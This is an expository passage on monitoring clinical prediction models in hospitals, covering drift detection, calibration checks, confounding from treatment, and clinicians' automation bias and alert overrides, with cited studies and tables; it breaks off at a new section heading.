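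The team retrained the model whenever the detector raised an alarm, which worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best version tested 1,000 hospital stays at a time and retrained on the previous 60 days of data, which allowed for delays in recording outcomes. Longer training made the model lose older patterns and fit recent ones too closely.

Subasri and colleagues report that retraining raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving the model alone. That figure is hard to believe because AUROC can't exceed 1, so the model without retraining could have scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance. Yet its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.87 for the diagnostic groups they describe. Retraining plausibly improved AUROC, but the size of the reported gain may be an error.

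Automatic retraining is also risky when a data fault caused the shift. Suppose a drug is renamed and disappears from a model's inputs. The detector raises an alarm, and the software retrains the model on records in which no patient seems to take the drug. The retrained model no longer uses the drug in its predictions, and when somebody repairs the code, the inputs shift again. A hospital should find the cause of a shift before deciding whether to retrain the model or repair the data.

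### Faults in small groups

A fault that affects few patients may barely change a hospital's overall alert rate. For example, in a hospital with 1,000 patients and 50 alerts a day, ten transplant patients might account for four of the alerts. If a mapping error stops all four, the overall rate falls from 5% to 4.6%. If the rate's standard deviation is 1 percentage point, this drop is 0.4 standard deviations, which is less than the cumulative sum's allowance of 0.5. The shortfall therefore doesn't build up on average, and any alarm would be due to chance. A separate chart for transplant patients would show their alert rate falling from 40% to zero.

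Combining hospitals can hide a fault in the same way. In *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025) simulated four sites using the same model to predict how breast cancers would respond to chemotherapy. They added artificial drift to the predictions and looked for it with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. They calculated significance by repeated random resampling, because the standard formula can mislead with small groups and repeated tests.

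| Monitoring method | Drift missed | False alarms when there was no drift |
|---|---|---|
| All sites combined | 45% | 7% |
| Each site compared with its own past | 14% | 14% |
| Each site compared with all sites' past | 10% | 35% |

Monitoring each site separately found much more of the drift than monitoring their combined output, but it doubled the rate of false alarms. Comparing each site with a shared baseline raised that rate further, because the sites already differed from one another. One site had only 11 patients in its baseline, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real hospitals. Still, the results suggest that a vendor monitoring the combined output of all its customers could easily miss a fault at one of them.

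Charting every site, ward, age group and diagnosis separately multiplies the false alarms, so a hospital has to choose which groups to monitor. It makes sense to start with groups whose care depends most on the model and groups whose data reach it in an unusual way, such as patients transferred from another hospital.

Sorting scores by something other than time or patient group can also expose faults. In Bern, Noori and colleagues sorted 223,840 logged predictions by the age of the patient's latest lactate blood test, which helps show whether the circulation is failing. Among patients whose circulation would fail within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the test was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned that doctors test less when they are less worried, so an old result made a deteriorating patient look safe.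 A clinician who watched the score fall might well have thought that the patient was recovering.

BEACON's developers tested for this kind of problem before deployment and found only a small effect, partly because the test left out times when lactate data were missing. A chart of average scores over time would not have revealed the problem either, because the model behaved this way from the start.

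### When a change means harm

Many shifts are harmless. Guan, Bates and Zhou point out in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (2025) that a model may work as well as before on patients of a different age. But a new guideline can make a model out of date while its inputs and scores stay the same. The hospital can't detect this from charts of inputs, scores or alerts, so it has to compare predictions with outcomes.

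Dolin and colleagues therefore want hospitals to test for shift and harm separately. Each test starts from an assumption that the data may contradict:

- Shift: the patients' data have the same distribution as before.
- Harm: M_before − M_after ≤ τ

M is a measure of performance such as AUROC, and τ is the largest drop that the hospital will accept. If τ is 0.03 and AUROC has fallen from 0.80 to 0.79, the model has got slightly worse but the hospital need not act. One proposal is to test for shift first, test for harm only if there is a shift, and then look for the patients most affected. This order saves effort because testing for harm requires outcomes, which someone may have to establish by reviewing records by hand. However, if the shift test misses a change, the hospital will not test for harm.

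Dolin and colleagues describe current monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive, and cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Their argument for formal tests is strongest where a hospital has hundreds of charts and can't investigate every odd-looking one. But they wrote a position paper, and most of the evidence for such tests comes from simulations like those in Toronto and at the British trusts. In Boston, people found the lead-test fault by looking at graphs, but nobody had looked at those graphs while the reminder was off. An automatic alarm could have sounded within days.

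Both approaches depend on a sound baseline. SystmOne's QRISK2 scores may have been wrong from 2009 onward, so a chart that began that year would have treated the faulty scores as normal. It might have raised an alarm only in June 2016, when a repair to the calculator corrected the scores.

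## Comparing predictions with what happened to patients

Comparing predictions with patient outcomes can show a hospital that a model has been wrong since it went live, because the comparison doesn't use the model's own past scores as the standard.

### Recomputing discrimination and calibration

Analysts start with the scores that staff saw at the time. Rerunning the model later can give different scores, because some data reach the record late. They match each stored score with the patient's outcome, compute the AUROC and compare it with the figure from before deployment.

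The simplest measure of calibration is the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E). The expected number is the sum of the predicted risks, so if 1,000 patients each have a predicted risk of 10%, it is 100. If 130 events occur, the ratio is 1.3. The standard deviation due to chance is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5 events, so an excess of 30 is very unlikely to be luck.

*A next-generation prediction risk model for acute myocardial infarction* recommends checking this ratio at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and recalibrating the model if the ratio moves 20% from its reference value. Chance alone will almost never cause such a change at a hospital that expects 400 events per quarter, but it will cause one in about three out of ten reviews at a hospital that expects 25.

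An O/E of 1 can also hide errors that cancel out. Analysts therefore fit a line:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

A perfectly calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. The number b is the calibration slope, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. If a is 0 and b is 0.8, the actual risk is about 2.5% for patients with a predicted risk of 1%, and about 85% for patients with a predicted risk of 90%.

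*A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) describes a test that a hospital can update as each outcome arrives. The test sorts patients into fixed risk groups and keeps four running totals for each: observed events, expected events, the variance expected from chance and the number of patients. In simulations with ten groups, it detected a slope of 0.8 in 99% of runs after 2,000 patients, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. The totals go back to the model's launch, so years of good results can mask a recent fault. A hospital that wants to follow drift has to restart the totals every month or quarter.

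Other methods adjust the period automatically. Guan and colleagues describe one that updates the calibration curve as outcomes arrive, raises an alarm when the error passes a limit, and selects a recent stable stretch of data for recalibration. Another method estimates calibration without outcomes, using summaries such as the average risk score. It is faster but, like charts of scores, can miss a change that affects only outcomes.

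### How long the outcomes take

How soon a hospital can check a prediction depends on how long the outcome takes to occur and be confirmed. If a model predicts low blood pressure in the next 15 minutes, the hospital can check the prediction within the hour. Sepsis can take days to confirm. For readmission within 30 days, the figures for patients discharged in January are complete only in early March. A full check of QRISK2 takes ten years because it predicts the risk of cardiovascular disease over that period.

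For slow outcomes, Feng and colleagues suggest monitoring a faster one as a substitute. If a model predicts 30-day survival, the hospital can track how well the model's scores predict five-day survival. The substitute doesn't have to be perfect, because a false alarm leads only to an investigation. But early and late deaths can have different causes, so the model could get worse at predicting late deaths while still predicting five-day survival equally well.

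### Drift in models that hospitals use

Few hospitals have published such comparisons. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) found 39 publications that described specific monitoring methods, but only nine reported that anyone had tested or used them in a clinic.

Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed two models running at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One, LACE+, predicts readmission within 30 days. Its monthly ratio of observed to expected readmissions (O/E) showed no significant trend for two and a half years from January 2018. It may have begun to fall in the last year of data, to March 2022. A falling ratio could mean that the model had started to overestimate risk, or that the hospital had got better at preventing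 readmissions. The hospital also couldn't count readmissions to other hospitals.

The other model, VSAIL, predicts suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. The team tracked how many patients staff would have to screen to find one true case. The monthly median was 19 in the first year. In February 2021 it jumped to 136 because the hospital had started using the model on a much broader group of patients, few of whom were at risk. Among patients like those in the original group, it was still only 22, so anyone tracking only the overall figure would have wrongly concluded that the model had become much less accurate.

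Several newer studies also found modest drift or none:

- *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in CAN, a risk model used across the US Veterans Health Administration. It treated the pandemic separately, as a period of sudden drift.
- *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) found that a heart-risk model in British general practice began to overestimate risk as time passed, probably because heart disease was becoming less common. The error was not large.
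- *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a statistically significant but modest fall in AUROC for a model that predicts death after surgery. The original model had also covered outpatients, so drift may not be the reason.

Calibration can get much worse even when AUROC does not fall. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on records from the next six years. Its average AUROC rose slightly, from 0.860 to 0.875, but the average daily error in the number of beds it predicted went from 0.04 to 7.42, mostly because of events between 2020 and 2022. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, which is little help to someone who needs an accurate total to plan beds. Retraining every six months raised AUROC to 0.893, and retraining every three months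 did no better.

*Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems after deployment, also identifies calibration drift as a consistent early sign of failure and recommends rolling checks of the calibration slope. It finds that worsening performance was more consistently associated with changes in how staff worked than with changes in the patient population.

### Three definitions of sepsis

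A hospital also has to decide what counts as the event the model predicts. Doctors have no single test for sepsis, so analysts identify cases from combinations of orders, test results and vital signs.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared three definitions of sepsis during a silent deployment of version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model. The study used 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston between March and August 2024. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, and the hospitals had trained the model on it. SEP-1 is the basis for official reports on the quality of American hospitals. The Adult Sepsis Event (ASE) is meant for public health statistics and requires both sustained antibiotic treatment and organ failure.

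AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes positive predictive value across all thresholds. A model that guessed at random would have an AUPRC equal to the share of visits with sepsis. The "times chance" column, calculated from the published figures, divides AUPRC by that share. Lead time is how long before sepsis onset the score crossed a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alerts.

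| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC | Times chance | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 0.24 | 8 | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 0.16 | 13 | 4.5 hours |
| ASE | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 0.11 | 6 | 1.4 hours |

In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the model did best on SEP-1 by AUROC and by AUPRC relative to chance. They conclude that performance was highest for Sepsis-3, which is true of raw AUPRC, but that measure favors Sepsis-3 because it counts more than twice as many cases as SEP-1. Part of the difference in lead time comes from when each definition places the onset of sepsis. Median onset was 1.7 hours after arrival for ASE and 5.8 hours for SEP-1, so the model had less time to give a warning before ASE onset.

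If a hospital switched its monitoring from Sepsis-3 to SEP-1, the observed number of cases and the O/E ratio would both fall by 59%, even though the patients and their scores were the same. An alarm with a 20% limit would go off at once. The definition could also change without anyone at the hospital choosing it, because a revised version of ASE is already under consideration.

The choice of patients affects AUROC just as much. In about two-thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and most of those patients were easy to rank as low-risk. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, AUROC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75.

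### When treatment makes a correct prediction look wrong

Unlike a silent deployment, a live model is supposed to change what happens to patients. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of sepsis. Without the model, 40 of them would develop it, but the alerts prompt early treatment that prevents half of these cases. When the monitor compares the 40 expected cases with the 20 observed, the model appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two.

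The hospital then recalibrates the model, which now gives the same kind of patient a 20% risk. If the threshold for an alert is 30%, these patients no longer trigger alerts or get early treatment, and 40 of the next 100 become cases. The monitor now correctly reports that the model underestimates risk by a factor of two, an error the hospital introduced by acting on the monitor's first report, which was wrong.

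This problem is called confounding medical intervention. It resembles the asthma case, in which good treatment made high-risk patients look low-risk, except that here the model prompts the treatment. Outcomes alone can't show whether this is happening or the model really is overestimating risk. If the true risk had been 20% all along and the treatment had done nothing, the monitor would have shown the same 20 cases.

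In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) use a simulation, which they first published in *NEJM AI*, to show how far treating flagged patients can lower a model's AUROC. They took a published model and its patients' records and simulated treatment for some flagged patients who had in fact gone untreated. If such a patient had the predicted event, the simulation removed the event with a set probability. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model and its scores stayed the same. Most of the remaining events were in patients with low scores, so the model seemed to rank patients backwards.

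Alerts can also bias the comparison in the model's favor. Sepsis-3 and ASE both count a blood culture or antibiotics as evidence of infection, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order them can help a patient meet the definition, which makes the alert look correct.

A prediction can also come true because doctors act on it. Suppose a model predicts poor survival for a group of cancer patients, and doctors stop offering them a treatment that would have helped. More of them die, and the model still looks accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients in this way and keep good discrimination. It also shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions, because useful decisions would have changed the outcomes. A fall in AUROC can therefore mean either that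 doctors' decisions improved outcomes or that the model has got worse, and a hospital needs some way to tell which.

### Withholding some alerts

The most reliable solution is to hide the alerts for a random sample of patients and compare predictions with outcomes in that group. Random selection makes the sample resemble the other patients, so the hospital doesn't need a theory of how doctors respond to alerts.

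Withholding alerts harms some of those patients. If the hospital in the example has 1,000 such alerts a year and withholds 5% of them, 50 patients get no alert. About 20 of them develop sepsis, and early treatment would have prevented about ten of those cases. The hospital gets an estimate of the true risk with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Feng and colleagues call random withholding the best approach statistically, but point out that hospital quality programs usually allow only minor variations on standard care. Ansari and colleagues add that the ethical objection gets stronger as clinicians come to rely on the model. Withholding is easiest to defend early on, when nobody knows whether the alerts help.

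### Looking only at untreated patients or early scores

A hospital can instead leave out everyone who received the treatment, since treatment can't have changed the outcomes of the rest. But untreated patients are not typical. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* found that AUROC was lower among untreated patients for nearly every algorithm and treatment, typically by less than 0.05. A hospital that compared the AUROC for untreated patients with an earlier one for all patients would see a drop even if the model had not become less accurate.

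*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that the method can still work for calibration, because it compares patients with the same predicted risk. It needs one of two assumptions. The stronger one is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would have had the event. The weaker one allows that choice to be biased, as long as the bias stays the same over time.

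Suppose doctors spot and treat some of the sickest patients in a group with an average risk of 40%, so that only 30% of the untreated patients have the event. If that ten-point gap stays constant, a rise in the rate among untreated patients from 30% to 35% correctly shows that the group's risk has risen by five points. But if doctors meanwhile get better at spotting the sickest patients, that rate may stay at 30% and hide the rise in risk.

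A model's errors are harder to detect when clinicians trust it. In one simulation, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the model went wrong mainly for high-risk patients, the alarm came much later than it did with less trusting clinicians, because hardly any untreated high-risk patients were left to monitor.

Feng and colleagues also tried the method on past records of 2,434 patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. They excluded patients who had received at least two anti-nausea drugs. The chart began to rise in May 2020, but the alarm did not sound until late in the year. The outcome takes little time to observe, so most of the delay came from waiting for enough patients to distinguish a real change from chance. The researchers had accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm, and a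 stricter limit would have delayed the alarm further.

Another option is to keep all patients but use only scores from before treatment began. This tests whether the model adds information beyond what doctors already have, because a score that rises after a doctor orders antibiotics may just reflect the order. Dutta and colleagues cite an earlier test in which the AUROC of version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model fell from 0.62 to 0.47 under this restriction. For version 2, they report no significant loss, which holds for scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order. But with scores from before the first lactate test, AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. This is arguably the most relevant result, because doctors often order lactate when they suspect sepsis.

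Even when an evaluation uses early scores, an alert still counts as a false alarm if it leads to treatment that prevents the event.

### Correcting for the effect of treatment

Ansari and colleagues propose keeping every patient and calculating how many events the model prevented:

corrected positive predictive value = observed value − (effect of the model ÷ share of patients with an alert)

The effect of the model is the change in the overall event rate that it causes, so it is negative if the model prevents events. Suppose the 100 patients in the example are part of a group of 1,000, and none of them would have had early treatment without an alert. Treatment lowers their risk by 20 points, and 10% of the group receive it, so the model lowers the overall event rate by 2 points. The observed value is 20%, and the corrected value is

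0.20 − (−0.02 ÷ 0.10) = 0.40

which is the true risk. The result depends on knowing how well the treatment works. If the hospital believes that it lowers risk by 10 points instead of 20, the formula gives 30%, and the monitor reports an overestimate that doesn't exist. Estimating the effect from hospital records is hard because sicker patients get more treatment, and no test can show that the analysts have accounted for every such difference. The error matters less if the model changes who gets treated without raising the number treated, as when it helps to allocate beds in a full intensive care unit.

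The correction worked well on a million simulated patients, but Ansari and colleagues have not tested it in a hospital. It covers only models that make one prediction per patient, which excludes a sepsis model that gives a new score every 15 minutes. It also assumes that clinicians react only to alerts. If so, patients without an alert get the same care as before, and the share of them who have the event needs no correction. A hospital can then count the cases its model misses even if it can't tell how many of its alerts were right.

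Ansari and colleagues warn that adding treatment to the model as another input can move its predictions even further from what happens to patients. Treated patients are usually sicker, so the model learns to associate treatment with higher risk.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compare several ways to detect a decline in such models. Their example is a model that predicts readmission and leads doctors to book a follow-up appointment within five days for some patients. They simulated three tests, each with doctors choosing freely and with random assignment of appointments:

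1. The average predictive values must stay above set limits.
2. The predictive values must stay above set limits in each of several chosen groups of patients.
3. Predicted risks must not be more extreme than the true risks in any group.

The first two need weights to make up for missing patients. If a certain kind of patient has only a 10% chance of going without an appointment, each patient who goes without one counts as ten. The more closely doctors follow the model, the larger and less reliable these weights become. A hospital without random assignment also has to spend time learning how its doctors respond to the model before it can start monitoring.

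The third test needs no weights and was consistently the most powerful. If doctors choose freely, the test still assumes that analysts know every factor that affects both the choice and the outcome. It is also harder to interpret, because an alarm may come from a small group for which the model never worked well. Random assignment sped up detection when the change affected patients with an appointment, but slowed it when the change affected those without one.

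Feng and colleagues also ran a chart with no correction. It detected the change fastest when risk changed for every patient, but partly because the chart's figures had already dropped when the model went live and doctors began to act on its predictions. In other simulations it was among the slowest. Ansari and colleagues object that the corrected tests show whether performance has changed but not by how much, so a hospital still wouldn't know how far to recalibrate the model.

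### Why one absurd score rarely stands out

These methods are of little use for checking a single prediction. Suppose a model gives a man without an appendix a 30% risk of appendicitis, and he stays well. Among patients whose risk really is 30%, 70% also stay well, so his outcome doesn't show that the score is wrong, even though it is absurd.

Outcomes are more informative about groups of patients. If software lost the code for kidney disease, patients with that diagnosis would have more heart attacks than their scores predicted. A hospital that calculated the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) for each major diagnosis could detect the error without a specific rule for it. But telling a true risk of 11% from a predicted 9% with reasonable confidence takes about 1,700 patients, all followed until the outcome is known.

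For QRISK2, comparing predictions with outcomes would have meant following patients for ten years. The first patients given wrong scores, in 2009, reached the end of that period in 2019, three years after TPP repaired the calculator. Counting heart attacks in the first year or two would have been quicker, but there would have been far fewer of them to count. Statins would also have complicated the comparison, because GPs prescribed them to patients with high scores.

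Some input errors are too small to detect by comparing predictions with outcomes. Noori and colleagues describe a model that the Israeli health organization Clalit uses to decide which chronically ill patients nurses should contact first. In mid-2023, a chart of the model's inputs showed a shift in results for lactate dehydrogenase, a blood enzyme, which let Clalit find the fault without waiting to see who was hospitalized. A later simulation estimated that if nobody had corrected the values, the predicted risk of hospitalization would have changed by more than one percentage point for about 1% of patients after 18 months.

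## Whether clinicians notice a wrong prediction

Clinicians read most scores long before anyone knows the outcome, so they have a chance to reject implausible ones early. In experiments, however, they often follow wrong predictions, even when contradicting evidence is on the same screen.

### A randomized test of biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

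Participants worked on two vignettes without the model and then saw its predictions for six more. The model was reasonably accurate for three of the six, but the researchers had deliberately biased it for the other three, for example by training it to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. A random half of the participants also saw an explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on.

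Without a model, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased predictions worsened diagnosis about four times as much as the accurate ones improved it. On these figures, showing predictions without heatmaps would improve diagnosis overall only if fewer than about one in five were similarly biased.

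The heatmaps should have shown clinicians that the model was biased. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that some highlighted low bone density, which is a sign of age, not pneumonia. But showing the heatmaps restored only 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy that clinicians lost because of the biased predictions. That gain could be due to chance, though a moderate benefit is still possible, since the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

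The biased predictions were wrong but plausible. Many 80-year-olds in respiratory failure have pneumonia, so a high score for one of them looks ordinary, and three biased cases are too few for a clinician to notice a pattern. The study therefore shows that clinicians miss plausible errors, but not whether they would reject a score that contradicts the chart.

### Later experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard contradictory information. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only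 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested a prediction more like the risk scores that hospitals use on wards. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, they asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to rate their concern about each of ten patients from 0 to 10. Participants always saw the patients' vital signs and laboratory results. In some conditions they also saw a predicted risk of an emergency, notes on the relevant data, or both.

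Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate predictions improved performance by 50–60%, while the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. Performance measured how much more concerned participants were about emergencies than about other patients, so a fall of more than 100% presumably means they became more concerned about the patients who were not emergencies. Notes on data that contradicted the prediction had very little effect. Rayo said the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Most participants were students, but this is the best evidence so far that people may follow a score that conflicts with the patient's own facts.

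Clinicians sometimes accept predictions they doubt. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 recommendations each, of which 11 were wrong. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them, even though they learned after every case whether the advice had been right. The researchers recruited the participants through an online panel and did not check their credentials.

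Dermatologists were more likely to reject a language model's wrong answer when they judged that none of its sources supported it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions before seeing the model's answer and its sources. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no source supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so some of the gap may come from harder questions. Answering first may also have made the physicians more willing to disagree with the model.

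General training in AI seems to give clinicians only weak protection against wrong outputs. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors still did significantly worse than those who received error-free suggestions.

A warning about the specific case may help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians worked through six vignettes, three of which came with seriously flawed ChatGPT advice. Half also saw the chatbot's usual accuracy and a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other language models, and they scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so we can't tell which helped.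 Like Stanford's warnings for brain scans, the traffic-light signal would fail on errors that all the models share.

### What happens when the model withholds a prediction

Hiding doubtful predictions seems safer than asking clinicians to resist them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians and the same three lung and heart conditions. The researchers knew the true diagnoses and withheld every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. Clinicians saw a message that the model deferred to them in place of each withheld prediction.

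| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw those predictions. Some may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although all of them had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. The rise in missed treatments was 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and only 2 points among those who had. A real abstention method would also show clinicians some wrong predictions.

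### One bad score in a thousand

In most of these experiments, between 30% and 52% of the predictions were wrong or biased. Errors can be much rarer in practice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 120 wrong predictions among 5,264 (2.3%) in a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology.

Rare things are harder to spot. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists. They spread these over nine months, so that only about 1% of all the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were found by all six in this second reading. It took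 place in a laboratory, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

Experience does little to help clinicians notice wrong predictions. Suppose a nurse reviews 40 scores on each of 250 working days, and one score in 1,000 is wrong. She sees 10,000 scores a year, ten of them wrong. If she catches seven of the ten and mistakenly flags 2% of the correct scores, she raises about 207 flags, of which only about one in 30 is right. She makes about 203 mistakes, while a colleague who accepts every score makes ten. She therefore learns to flag less. She also has little chance to learn what a wrong score looks like, because nobody tells her about the three she missed, and the seven she caught may each have had a different cause.

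People check more carefully after seeing an error, but perhaps only briefly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study from outside medicine, had people check the work of AI agents. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but a similar effect in hospitals could fade before the next wrong score appears, because a nurse may see hundreds of correct scores between two wrong ones.

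Evans and colleagues suggest using inserted cases as a routine audit. Each week, a hospital could add one invented patient with a score known to be wrong to a nurse's list, then tell her whether she caught the error. After a year, she would have seen 50 more examples, and the hospital would know her detection rate to within about 13 percentage points. The software would have to keep the invented patients out of real care, as it did in the mammogram study.

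### What overrides reveal

Clinicians override an alert when they dismiss it without doing what it recommends. *Why do users override alerts?* reports that staff override about 90% of decision support alerts. The clinicians in the experiments, who were too willing to follow advice, got help with a question they were already trying to answer, whereas many hospital alerts interrupt people who are doing something else. When too many alerts are irrelevant, staff stop paying attention even to the relevant ones, which is called alert fatigue.

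A high override rate is hard to interpret. In the Boston study of the Epic Sepsis Model, 14.5% of patients with an alert went on to have sepsis, so doctors who judged every alert correctly would override 85.5% of alerts. Doctors who dismissed alerts at random could have the same override rate, but they would also dismiss 85.5% of the correct alerts. A hospital therefore has to compare override rates for correct and false alerts, though treatment can make a correct alert look false by preventing the predicted event.

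The workflow can also be at fault. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, reviewed about 1,500 kinds of interruptive alert at the Mayo Clinic. Just 11 of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides in the first six months of 2023. A panel of staff explained why people overrode the most common ones, including these:

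| Alert | Override rate | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Home medications not verified | 99% | Doctors see it if they open the list before the pharmacist has finished |
| Suicidal thoughts | 98% | Any listed diagnosis such as depression can trigger it, whatever the reason for admission |
| Early screening for discharge | 86% | The hospital keeps it to comply with regulations |

These alerts follow simple rules, but alerts from a prediction model can have the same problems. A sudden change in overrides can also have more than one explanation. Overrides of an alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the Mayo Clinic ended its universal mask requirement. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic.

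Doctors sometimes override an alert without disagreeing with it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, which are all sensible responses.

Asking staff why they overrode an alert helps only if they give a real reason. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that staff at two Saudi hospitals chose no reason for 38% of overridden alerts. They typed their own reason for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

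The few real comments can still help reveal faulty alerts. Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors* describes how a student at Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group now called Mass General Brigham, found five faulty alerts by chance while reading override comments. The group then examined 120 alert rules that had attracted comments. According to Extract Systems' *Identifying broken clinical decision support alerts using natural language processing*, 62 were broken and 13 more needed improvement. Ranking the rules by number of comments was worse than a random order for finding the broken ones. Looking for comments in which clinicians sounded irritated worked well, and a program trained to classify the text worked best. Partners now reviews the comments daily.

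### When people did catch the fault

Despite these weaknesses, users and patients often find faults. In a collection of 68 alert malfunctions from American institutions, user complaints were the most common way the malfunctions were discovered, according to Healthcare IT News. GPs and patients found QCovid's diabetes error within days, and nurses in Michigan got the sepsis alerts paused.

They had several advantages over the participants in the experiments. One was that they had information the model lacked. A vignette reader has only the information on the page, much of which the model also has, while a nurse can look at the patient. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* notes that nurses often recognize changes in pallor or slight changes in mental state. The women on the shielding list knew that they did not have diabetes.

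Seeing many odd cases close together also helped GPs notice errors in QCovid's shielding lists. They didn't have this advantage with QRISK2, whose errors came up one at a time.

Finally, the clinicians could easily complain to someone. A GP could call a journalist, and a nurse could tell the people who ran the alerts. A comment box in the alert takes less effort than a formal incident report.

None of this helps much when a model fails to raise an alarm. A falsely low score, like the missing reminders Wright and colleagues found in Boston, gives busy staff no reason to look at the patient.

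### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

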